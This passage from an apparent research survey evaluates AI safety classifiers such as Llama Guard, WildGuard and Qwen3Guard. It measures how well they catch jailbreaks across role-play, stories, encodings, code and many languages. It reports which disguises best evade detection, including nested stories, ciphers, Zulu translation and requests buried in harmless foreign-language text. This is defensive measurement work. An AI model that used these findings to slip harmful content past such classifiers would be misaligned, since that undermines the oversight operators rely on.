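This arrangement helps most with personas that contain explicit instructions to break rules. The story of the old cook who teaches her apprentice to make the soup contains no instruction to ignore anything, so Prompt Guard 2 should label it benign under Meta's definition. It should also label a similar story benign when that story contains a harmful request, which leaves the operator dependent on Llama Guard alone to catch the request.

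Meta reports that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% in version 1 to 97.5% in version 2, on a private test built from datasets it had not used for training. Meta now tells developers to migrate to version 2.

But these figures depend heavily on the test. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured 86.9% recall for Prompt Guard, apparently the first version, at the same false-positive rate on their own collection of jailbreaks. That is about 66 points above Meta's figure for the first version. Either Meta's test had harder jailbreaks, or its harmless prompts looked more like attacks and required a stricter threshold.

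### IBM's jailbreak label

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a single IBM model that checks for jailbreaking as well as violence, profanity and other risks. An operator chooses which risk to check. Of these social and security risks, only jailbreaking applies to prompts but not responses.

IBM's definition is broader than Meta's because it includes attempts to obtain content that is only undesired. In one example from the paper, someone politely asks, out of curiosity, what rules people usually follow when choosing passwords. The stated purpose sounds harmless and might be false, but the question uses no persona and doesn't try to override anything, so Prompt Guard 2 should pass it under Meta's definition. IBM's label could catch mild hypotheticals that Prompt Guard is not designed to find, but it could also flag people who really are curious about passwords.

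Annotators agreed less on whether a prompt was a jailbreak than on any other category. Three annotators labeled each of 7,000 prompts and replies for the first round of training data, and their agreement was 0.725 for jailbreaks and between 0.817 and 0.894 for the other categories. The example in their guidelines, a user who needs help hacking a computer to save humanity, is easy to recognise. A request with a plausible excuse is harder because annotators have to guess the user's intentions.

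Like Google, IBM took only the opening messages of conversations from HH-RLHF for this round. It added synthetic jailbreaks to make up for the lack of adversarial examples.

### Retraining from one example

Users will invent new jailbreaks after the release, whatever the first training set contains. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore studied how quickly a guard model can adapt in *Rapid Response*. They placed Llama Guard 2 in front of three chatbots and attacked the combination with six jailbreak strategies.

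The researchers assumed that an operator had noticed only one successful example of each strategy. They gave each example to a language model, which summarised the strategy and made 1,000 attempts to imitate it with other harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and ordinary messages from WildChat, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate close to the original system's.

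The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 99.6% on new requests that used the same strategies. The imitations were important to this drop. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across the known strategies and their variants, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

These numbers measure the guard model and the chatbot together. An attack also fails when the guard model misses it but the chatbot refuses, so the drop in attack success does not equal the guard model's recall.

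### Weekly retraining on a model's own labels

Piet and colleagues studied how fast a detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a site where people shared and voted on templates. The researchers used the votes to simulate which templates people would have chosen each day, then filled the templates with harmful requests from other datasets.

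A detector with 3 billion parameters was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The decline is slow, but with many users even a few percent can mean a large number of missed prompts.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The current detector labeled that week's prompts, and the researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, average recall was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt gave the same 99.7%.

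Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels needs enough labeled data at the start. When the researchers started with only one week of labeled data, this method gave a recall of 97.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly below the 98.0% for a detector that they never retrained. Retraining on correct labels gave 99.8%. The detector's own labels likely do worse because each missed jailbreak enters the next round of training as a harmless example, which can reinforce the detector's mistakes.

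### Llama Guard 3 and ten kinds of disguise

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on 1,879 harmful requests. They also disguised each request in ten ways, which produced 18,790 jailbreak prompts. The model flagged 81.64% of the plain requests and 57.48% of the disguised ones.

It would be a mistake to attribute all 24 points to role-play. Five of the disguises are templates, including personas such as DAN. Two hide the request in computer code, two encode the letters, and one translates the request into Zulu. Llama Guard 3 flagged less than 5% of the prompts in either encoding and 32.73% of those in Zulu. Since each disguise has the same number of prompts, the other seven must average about 76%:

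(10 × 57.48 − 2.55 − 4.84 − 32.73) / 7 ≈ 76.4

The templates and code together therefore lowered recall by only about 5 points on average, and most of the reported drop came from encoding and translation. One persona could still work much better than another.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 940 of the disguised prompts, about 94 for each disguise. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of about 4 million extra parameters. On the prompts kept for testing, recall rose from 57.65% to 92.31%. Decoding or translating the prompt before classifying it raised recall further, to 94.05%.

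However, every fine-tuning example was labelled "unsafe". The model could have learned to recognise the ten disguises without using the request itself, the shortcut that WildGuard's harmless disguised prompts were meant to prevent. The test doesn't rule this out, because its 2,000 harmless prompts are ordinary instructions with no disguise.

The false-positive rate on those ordinary instructions did rise a little. Yang and colleagues combine recall and the false-positive rate into one score:

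score = √[recall × (1 − false-positive rate)]

The fine-tuned model scored 95.64% without the decoding step, which implies a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.9564² / 0.9231 ≈ 0.9%. The same calculation for the original Llama Guard 3 gives about 0.1%. Both rates are low, but the operator of a role-playing game would need to know how often the fine-tuned model flags a harmless persona.

### Disguises absent from the training data

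For persona templates, there is a good case that guard models only need more examples. People reuse these templates, so one that a model has learned will probably appear again. The 3,000 prompts that Piet and colleagues sampled from JailbreakChat came from only 76 templates, an average of 39 each. Retraining can also take little compute. Yang and colleagues needed 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

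The case is weaker for disguises that are missing from the training data. Peng and colleagues tested a new variant of each of their six strategies and found that attack success fell by 93.6%, nearly as much as for the known versions. But the variants were fairly close to the originals. One strategy, for example, hides the request in a document that the chatbot has to complete. The known version used a table or a program, and the new one used a paragraph of text. Because the training data included an example of every strategy, the result shows transfer within a strategy but is little evidence of transfer to a new one.

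Piet and colleagues also tested two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from their data. Their weekly retrained detector, which caught 99.7% of the familiar jailbreaks, caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful replies. A second system, which tested whether a suspicious template also unlocked other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%, respectively.

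A new story probably differs less from a guard model's training data than some of these attacks do, since GCG often produces unnatural-looking text. AutoDAN's text tends to be more readable, though, and the detector did no better on it. The exact figures shouldn't be applied to role-play, but they show that a detector can have excellent recall on known jailbreaks and very poor recall on new ones.

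Stories pose a further problem because a user can write one for a single request, leaving no template for others to copy or for developers to collect. Piet and colleagues removed 1,036 single-purpose role-plays, many of them long stories, from one of their sources because they could not combine them with other requests. That was reasonable for a study of reusable jailbreaks, but their 99.7% figure therefore covers personas much better than stories.

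They also discarded that source's harmless prompts, many of which came from role-play and world-building forums, and used WildChat messages to represent ordinary traffic. Peng and colleagues also used WildChat, after filters had removed inappropriate content. The low false-positive rates in these studies may therefore not hold on a site where most users write fiction.

It remains unclear how much a guard model learns about stories from examples of other disguises, because neither WildGuard nor the three retraining studies report a direct test. Such a test would involve training a guard model on personas and hypotheticals but no stories, then scoring it on matched pairs of plain requests and stories, both harmful and harmless.

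## Checking the reply instead of the prompt

Retraining a guard model helps with disguises that resemble its training data, but users can write new stories. An operator can avoid part of this problem by checking the chatbot's reply. A user can hide the purpose of a request in a story about an old cook's last evening or a lecture on trade secrets, but a reply that reveals the recipe has to contain the ingredients and the amounts. Checking the reply also means the guard model doesn't have to predict what a request for fiction will produce.

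This argument assumes that the guard model recognises harmful material inside dialogue or narration, and that it judges the reply by the reply's own content, although the model's input normally includes the prompt too.

### Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard with and without the reply

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave the same guard models either a prompt alone or the prompt with its reply. They had seven open-weight chatbots answer about 6,000 prompts and used a language model to label whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. Fewer than 4% did. These are the results on their test data:

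| Guard model | Input | AU-PRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt | 0.037 | 5.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt and reply | 0.252 | 17.4% | 44.6% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 0.041 | 6.0% | 83.9% |
| WildGuard | Prompt and reply | 0.615 | 50.1% | 73.5% |

A random ranking would have an AU-PRC of about 0.036 here, so neither guard model could predict from the prompt which conversations would end in a harmful reply. This would be hard for any prompt classifier because the outcome depends on the chatbot. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one chatbot, only 18 drew one from all seven.

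Adding the reply greatly improved precision, which meant fewer false alarms, but recall fell for both models, and Llama Guard 3 missed more than half of the harmful replies. The labels may explain some of the misses. About five in six of the malicious prompts were prompt injections, and a chatbot that obeys an injection can count as complying with a malicious intent even when its reply contains nothing dangerous. After Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on their own labels, it had 87.6% recall and 74.9% precision. These results don't measure role-play, but they support the claim that replies contain information that prompts lack.

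### Confidence under jailbreaks

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compared how guard models classify prompts and replies under jailbreak attacks. They focused mainly on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the label it chose. When a well-calibrated model gives labels with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct.

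The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the labels into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ (share of items in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a guard model labels ten prompts. On eight of them its confidence averages 95%, but only five of the eight labels are right. On the other two its confidence averages 65%, and one of the two labels is right.

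ECE = 0.8 × |0.625 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.65| = 0.26 + 0.03 = 0.29, or 29%

Calibration matters to an operator who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. In this example, a reviewer who saw only the two low-confidence prompts would find one of the four mistakes.

Liu and colleagues used data from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and jailbreak attacks. One set contains 602 prompts produced by attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, along with chatbots' replies. Six of the guard models they tested can classify both prompts and replies, and these are their calibration errors:

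| Guard model | Plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Replies to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 50.5% | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, more permissive version | 59.4% | 54.4% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 13.1% |
| Average | 37.2% | 50.8% | 20.5% |

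All six models were worse calibrated on jailbreak prompts than on the replies. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text than the replies do, which fits the argument for checking replies. The plain prompts come from a different part of HarmBench, so the first two columns are not matched pairs.

A classifier with a high ECE doesn't necessarily miss many harmful prompts. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts despite its ECE of 34.9%. If every prompt in the set is harmful, as in HarmBench's plain set, that F1 means a recall of about 87%. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, so overconfidence could add at most about 13 points to the ECE. The rest would have to come from prompts that WildGuard flagged correctly but with too little confidence, and an operator who raised the threshold would start to miss those.

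The published averages don't separate personas or stories from other attacks. Liu and colleagues also left out ShieldGemma, because it checks one policy at a time and the benchmarks use different policies.

### Llama Guard's F1 on replies from ten chatbots

When a classifier checks replies, its score depends on which chatbot wrote them. When Liu and colleagues split the jailbreak replies by chatbot, the original Llama Guard's F1 ranged from 44.4% on replies from Llama 2 to 74.6% on replies from Koala, an older open-weight chatbot. WildGuard's ranged from 80.0% to 94.5%.

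Liu and colleagues attribute the variation partly to guard models that were trained on a single chatbot's replies. This doesn't explain Llama Guard's worst result very well, since Meta trained it on replies from its own Llama models. Eight of the nine guard models in the comparison had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, so the cause may be Llama 2 itself. If it refused more often than the other chatbots, its set would contain fewer harmful replies, which would lower F1 even if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same. The groups were also small, at 33 to 69 replies per chatbot.

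### Judging a draft before the real reply

An operator who checks finished replies pays to generate text that users may never see and makes users wait for the check. Checking the reply while the chatbot is still writing it can save time. After reading 30% of a reply, the classifiers that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned reached about 85–95% of the AU-PRC they had on full replies. This probably works because a refusal usually shows in the first sentence. In the old cook's story, though, the chatbot would comply from the start and might not reach the soup until the last paragraph.

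Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, check a cheap trial reply instead:

1. A very small language model writes 20 draft replies to the user's prompt. The two draft models in the main tests have 125 and 135 million parameters.
2. Llama Guard 2 classifies each draft together with the prompt. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a sign of a harmful prompt.
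3. If more than 15% of the drafts count as unsafe, which means at least four out of 20, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise the main chatbot answers, and no guard model checks its reply.

The small models' drafts can be badly written, since the user never sees them. The method relies on the fact that jailbreaks written for large models often work on small ones too. A jailbreak doesn't have to work on the small models every time, because they hardly ever produced an unsafe draft for a harmless prompt, so even an occasional unsafe draft suggests that the prompt is harmful.

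Cai and colleagues attacked three larger chatbots with GCG and AutoDAN, using 50 harmful requests. The 125-million-parameter draft model reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. It reduced them by 17.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the main chatbot's actual reply, but that advantage is uncertain because the standard deviation was 44.7%.

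Missed attacks fell by 32.4% on average, but by 57% for GCG and only 7.74% for AutoDAN, whose readable prompts are closer to role-play. When it checked only the prompt, Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B. The average AutoDAN improvement would raise this to about 74% if the reduction is relative, or 79% if it is in percentage points.

AutoDAN prompts also transferred less often from large models to small ones. In tests with one draft per prompt, the highest transfer rate was 0.53 for AutoDAN and 0.88 for GCG. A persona or story could also transfer poorly if the draft model is too weak to follow it.

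The savings in time are much clearer:

| What Llama Guard 2 reads | Time to reject an attack | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.3–0.4 seconds | 98% |
| Prompt and 20 drafts | 0.4–1.4 seconds | 98% |
| Prompt and full reply | Up to 8.8 seconds for Phi-3, over 334 for Qwen1.5-72B | 98–99% |

These times come from a single graphics card, and a commercial service would probably write the full reply faster. The accuracy figure is also somewhat doubtful. Cai and colleagues report 98% at the 15% threshold, but their analysis of other settings gives 95% at 20%, even though a higher threshold should block fewer harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from a general test of writing, reasoning and knowledge. On a site for crime fiction, the draft model might often write something violent, and four such drafts would be enough to block a harmless prompt.

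### Replies that stay in character

The draft method still depends on the guard model recognising harmful material. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests whether a reply's style affects this, using a language model to rewrite chatbots' replies as stories, news reports or bulleted lists. With the storytelling style, the share of harmful replies missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's own classifier, 20 points for ShieldGemma and 12 points for WildGuard. Llama Guard became slightly stricter, and its false-positive rate rose by 6 points.

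The rewriting barely changed human judgments, so the harmful material was apparently still there. A reply in which Bruno chats about his youth while he measures the ingredients could get past ShieldGemma even though the recipe is complete. All the guard models were slightly more accurate with bulleted lists, which suggests they detect harmful material more easily when it looks like instructions.

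Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Style Over Substance* that adding framing text to harmful replies, without changing the replies themselves, reversed up to 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts but almost none of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's.

### The fictional prompt as context

A guard model that reads the prompt along with the reply may let the prompt decide the label. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by taking 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replacing every reply with a single space. An empty reply is harmless whatever the user asked. These are the average probabilities that the guard models gave to "safe":

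| Guard model | After a safe prompt | After an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

This bias helps the guard model catch a harmful reply to a plain request, because the prompt already looks bad. With role-play, it could make a harmful reply harder to catch. If the model classifies the request for the old cook's story as harmless, it may classify the recipe as harmless too.

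Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to score the same harmful replies with and without their fictional prompts. The nearest evidence is in two separate sets of results from Liu and colleagues, who scored nearly the same HarmBench replies once with the plain request as context and once with the jailbreak prompt. Across nine guard models, calibration error averaged 19.8% with the plain requests and 20.3% with the jailbreak prompts. The error rose from 23.2% to 30.8% for the original Llama Guard and fell from 27.2% to 20.8% for Llama Guard 3.

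The jailbreak prompts therefore had no consistent effect on calibration, but they could still have changed recall. A guard model can miss more harmful replies and keep the same expected calibration error (ECE) if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

An operator could score each reply both with and without the prompt, and block it if either label is "unsafe". This would require a second run and probably cause more false positives. The prompt is sometimes necessary because a reply such as "two teaspoons, and stir until it thickens" means little without the question.

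### Harm spread over several turns

In some conversations, no single reply contains much for a guard model to flag. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) discusses a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had formed a deep attachment to a Character.AI chatbot with a fictional persona. According to the paper, the chatbot didn't give direct instructions for self-harm, but it validated the boy's depressive thoughts within a romantic role-play. The case study didn't test guard models, so it can't show what any of them would have flagged.

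Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, did test three guard models on longer conversations. Their benchmark has 1,000 synthetic dialogues about personal relationships, each with five user turns. In half of them the user wants to manipulate someone, for example by building affection before asking for money. In the other half the user may be a victim and wants advice. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard each checked the dialogues turn by turn, and a fixed refusal replaced any turn they flagged. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the finished dialogue still contained harmful help:

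| Chatbot | No guard | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard | HRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 46.9% | 29.6% | 45.2% | 43.4% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 44.0% | 29.5% | 42.3% | 39.9% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.4% | 23.2% | 36.8% | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4% | 24.7% | 36.5% | 36.0% | 0.0% |

On average, Llama Guard removed about a third of the harmful dialogues, Qwen3Guard about 6% and ShieldGemma about 2%.

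These numbers are weak evidence about role-play jailbreaks. The users in the benchmark ask for help with their own relationships, and the harm falls on another person. They don't ask the chatbot to play a character or write fiction, or try to make it drop its rules. Half of the dialogues mildly disguise the request with indirect wording, but the comparison of guard models combines them with the direct ones. Much of the harmful content, such as a schedule of affectionate messages, also falls outside the categories that general guard models usually cover.

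HRGuard, the system that Tan and colleagues built, keeps a running score so that small signs of manipulation can add up:

new total = 0.85 × old total + score for the current turn

The total cannot fall below zero. HRGuard intervenes when one turn scores at least 5, when the total reaches 6, or when it detects certain serious signs such as a false identity. Three turns that score 2.5 each give totals of 2.5, 4.6 and 6.4, so HRGuard would intervene at the third turn, although no single turn reached 5.

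The comparison's setup favours HRGuard. In the main results, HRGuard was told which users were manipulators and did not intervene in victims' conversations. Without that information, it wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims' dialogues with one chatbot and 5.2% with another. GPT-4o-mini also supplied both HRGuard's labels for each turn and the final judgments. The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. With Qwen2.5-7B as judge, the average rate of harmful help without any guard was only 8.9%, and a small Llama model rated the conversations as more harmful after HRGuard intervened.

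The results also don't show that memory of earlier turns explains HRGuard's lead over the general guard models. HRGuard usually stepped in around the second turn. In one test, it stepped in on 49.5% of dialogues with all its rules and on 45.5% when only the serious signs could trigger it. Rules that looked at single turns behaved much like rules that used the running total. Most of HRGuard's lead therefore probably comes from looking for relationship manipulation at all.

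## Role-play and harmful prompts in other languages

Nearly all the tests so far used English. A user could also write the old cook's story in Thai, with the request for the recipe in either Thai or English. If a guard model fails to flag the Thai story, the cause may be the story, the language or the combination of the two. More stories in the training data would help with the first cause, and more Thai would help with the second.

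### Where the non-English training data came from

The early guard models, including ShieldGemma and WildGuard, were trained mostly on English, and Inan and colleagues warned that the first Llama Guard might be unreliable in other languages. *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper about a Polish safety benchmark, lists the eight languages Llama Guard 3 supports as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In *MrGuard* (2025), Yang, Dan and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with their own multilingual guard model and described Llama Guard 3's training data as unknown.

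In April 2025, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) released PolyGuard, a family of guard models with a training set of 1.91 million interactions in 17 languages. According to *PL-Guard*, they started mainly from WildGuard's data, relied heavily on machine translation, and automatically converted WildGuard's risk categories into Llama Guard's. WildGuard's data contains both harmful and harmless disguised requests, so the translations should include some personas and stories in every language. However, a persona translated from an English-language forum may sound odd in Korean.

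Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on another multilingual guard model, puts Qwen3Guard's training data at more than 1.19 million collected and synthetic samples but gives no breakdown by language. An even split would give only about 10,000 samples per language. For languages other than English and Chinese, Alibaba tested Qwen3Guard on PolyGuard's test set and RTP-LX, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

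### F1 on replies in 17 languages

PolyGuard's test set has 1,709 conversations with labeled replies, each in 17 languages, and 16.6% of the replies are unsafe. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give F1 scores by language for several guard models. Their averages match those that Lenin and colleagues credit to Alibaba's report:

| Guard model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Average of 17 languages | English minus average |
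|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.4 | 55.3 | 46.8 | 53.4 | 13.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 51.3 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 46.8 | 4.5 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 74.5 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 63.5 | 11.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 77.7 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 78.4 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 0.8 |

Llama Guard 4 loses more than three times as many points outside English as Llama Guard 3 does, and its English score is also lower. An operator with users in several languages would therefore get worse results on this test after moving to the newer model.

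Official support for a language made little difference to Llama Guard 3's performance. Its F1 averages 66.9 in Spanish, French and Italian, which it officially supports, and 64.9 in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Russian, which it doesn't. Its score in Russian, 69.2, is higher than its score in Spanish, French or Italian. WildGuard loses less than 4 points in Spanish, French, Italian and Chinese but 30 in Arabic. Its performance probably depends on how much of each language its base model had learned, since similarity to English can't explain the result for Chinese.

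ShieldGemma's score is disputed. Lenin and colleagues point out that Mistral AI's Shieldstral report gives the 9B model 31.8 on PolyGuard's replies instead of 46.8. The two evaluations used different samples (29,240 and 29,053 items), but the difference is far too small to explain the 15-point gap, and four other guard models scored within 2 points of their earlier results. ShieldGemma is sensitive to the wording of its principles, so a different set-up could be the cause.

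On a different multilingual test, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 86.0 for ShieldGemma, 75.2 for Llama Guard 3 and 63.3 for Llama Guard 4. The ranking of guard models depends heavily on the test. Of the ten languages listed separately, Llama Guard 3 scores lowest in English (66.9) and highest in Arabic (80.0). These differences may come from the prompts rather than the languages if the prompts are not translations of one another.

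Wang and Li also report that their own guard model averages 97.2 on PolyGuard's replies, 19 points above the best Qwen3Guard model. Unusually, their model scores lower in English than in every other listed language. Overlap between its training data and the test would explain this, but there is no direct evidence of overlap.

### F1 on prompts

The differences are larger for prompts. The first column of scores below comes from Lenin and colleagues, who took the figures for Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard from Mistral's slightly different sample. The other two come from Wang and Li:

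| Guard model | PolyGuard prompts, average | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 68.0 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 62.1 | 37.6 | 41.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | – | 75.8 | 55.4 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 73.0 | 93.9 | 43.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 87.1 | 91.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 84.3 | 91.5 | 84.8 |

Alibaba's later comparison, *PGuard* (2026), gives PolyGuard-Qwen almost the same score, 86.9, on PolyGuard's prompts. PolyGuard-Qwen has an advantage there because its training and test data are both largely translated from WildGuard's data.

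WildGuard's F1 on RTP-LX falls by half outside English and is only 17.3 in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 scores slightly higher on average in other languages than in English, mainly because its English score is so low. RTP-LX consists of stand-alone insults, slurs and similar remarks, so these results are weak evidence of how the classifiers handle requests inside a story.

### Missed replies in Hindi and Thai

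Lenin and colleagues report missed harmful replies and false alarms separately for the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0. This 0.8-billion-parameter model scores a reply token by token while the chatbot writes it. Its developers trained it on about a million conversations from PolyGuard.

| Language | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
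| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |

HaloGuard misses nearly five times as many harmful replies in Hindi as in English. It also flags more harmless ones, so lowering the threshold for Hindi would add to an already high number of false alarms. Hindi was one of the 17 training languages, which suggests that including a language in the training data is not enough to close the gap. The F1 scores exaggerate the gap somewhat because so few of the replies are harmful. With an even mix of harmful and harmless replies, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 95 in English and 82 in Hindi.

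Even these error rates are probably too low, because the developers used the model's failures on this test set to generate more training data. The extra training cut the number of missed replies across all languages from 1,531 to 360.

The training labels have another weakness that matters for stories. An early English version of HaloGuard had mostly learned to judge the prompt instead of the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of replies, each with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt. It flagged only the unsafe reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in the rest.

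They corrected the English model with matched pairs of replies and marked the point where each unsafe reply becomes harmful. About half of those replies open with safe text. PolyGuard's labels apply only to whole replies, so outside English the model learned to treat an unsafe reply as unsafe from its first token. A Hindi story that reaches the soup recipe only in its last paragraph doesn't match what the model learned. The scores by language don't separate such replies from ones that are harmful throughout.

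### How much of the drop comes from language

Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, tested both languages and disguises, though not in a way that fully separates them. They collected 29,604 English prompts and used Google Translate to put each one into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. These are the shares of harmful prompts that three classifiers flagged:

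| Classifier | Plain requests, English | Plain requests, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.78% | 49.63% | 41.02% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 59.74% | 29.4% | 21.91% |

The small Llama Guard did no better than chance, so its steady 45% detection rate doesn't show robustness. Its precision was about 36%, the same as the share of harmful prompts in the test, which means it must also have flagged about 45% of the harmless prompts.

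The larger Llama Guard's recall fell by 17.8 points between plain English requests and jailbreaks in ten languages. To estimate how much of this comes from language, one can work out its recall on plain requests with the same mix of languages, one tenth English and nine tenths other:

0.1 × 58.78 + 0.9 × 49.63 ≈ 50.5

Language alone therefore accounts for about 8.2 of the 17.8 points, leaving 9.5. For OpenAI's API, by the same calculation, language accounts for 27.3 of 37.8 points, leaving 10.5.

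The remaining points cannot be attributed to role-play, because the plain requests come from one dataset, BeaverTails, while the jailbreaks start from requests in four others. Changing the dataset can have a large effect. In *DecipherGuard*, the same Llama Guard model flagged 81.64% of plain English requests, 23 points more than in this test. The change of dataset could therefore have hidden part of the disguises' effect or exaggerated it.

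The nine disguises include personas and stories, but also ciphers, computer code and translation into Zulu. It is unclear what Google Translate does to a ciphered request, or whether a Zulu request stays in Zulu after translation into Thai.

Another problem is that the jailbreak score combines all ten languages. The three invented cases below would each produce the reported 41.02%:

| Jailbreak recall in English | Jailbreak recall in the other nine | Loss from disguise in English | Loss from disguise in the other nine |
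|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 39.1% | 0.8 points | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 40.0% | 8.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 30% | 42.2% | 28.8 points | 7.4 points |

In the first case, disguising a harmful prompt as role-play hardly matters in English but does matter in other languages. In the third, it matters most in English. An operator deciding whether to collect more role-play prompts in Thai would want to know which case is closest to the truth.

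Llama Guard 3 flagged less than 30% of the prompts that used DeepInception, a template of stories within stories. It also flagged less than 30% of the prompts disguised in Zulu or in either kind of code, but at least 30% of those that used the persona templates DAN and AIM. This is some evidence that nested stories are harder to catch than well-known personas, though the result combines ten languages.

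Shan and Yang then trained their own guard model, SEALGuard, on 14,800 of the prompts. They started from SeaLLM, a chatbot for Southeast Asian languages. The training raised the share of harmful prompts it flagged from 15% to 97%, with 99% precision. Support for the languages was not enough without training as a guard model. But, as in *DecipherGuard*, the harmless prompts were not disguised, so it is unknown how often SEALGuard flags a harmless persona or story.

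### Prompts that mix languages

People who speak several languages often mix them in one message. Yang and colleagues tested this with MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that exists in ten languages. One version of the test mixes several languages within each request. Another puts the request among harmless text in a less widely used language. These are the F1 scores:

| Guard model | English | One language at a time, average | Mixed languages | Among harmless text |
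|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 8.7 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 62.8 | 81.8 | 45.6 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 92.4 |

Mixing languages within a prompt did little to lower the classifiers' scores further. Llama Guard 3 scored the same on mixed prompts as on prompts in a single language. WildGuard did much better on mixed prompts, possibly because they contained some English or another language it handles well.

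Harmless text around the request had a much larger effect. If every MultiJail request counts as harmful, precision is 100% and recall follows from F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

By this formula, Llama Guard 3's recall fell from about 63% to 5%. As in the old cook's story, the forbidden part is a clause in a longer text, but here the surrounding text was always in another language. Without a version that surrounds the same requests with English, we can't tell whether the guard model failed because of the language or because the request was a small part of the prompt.

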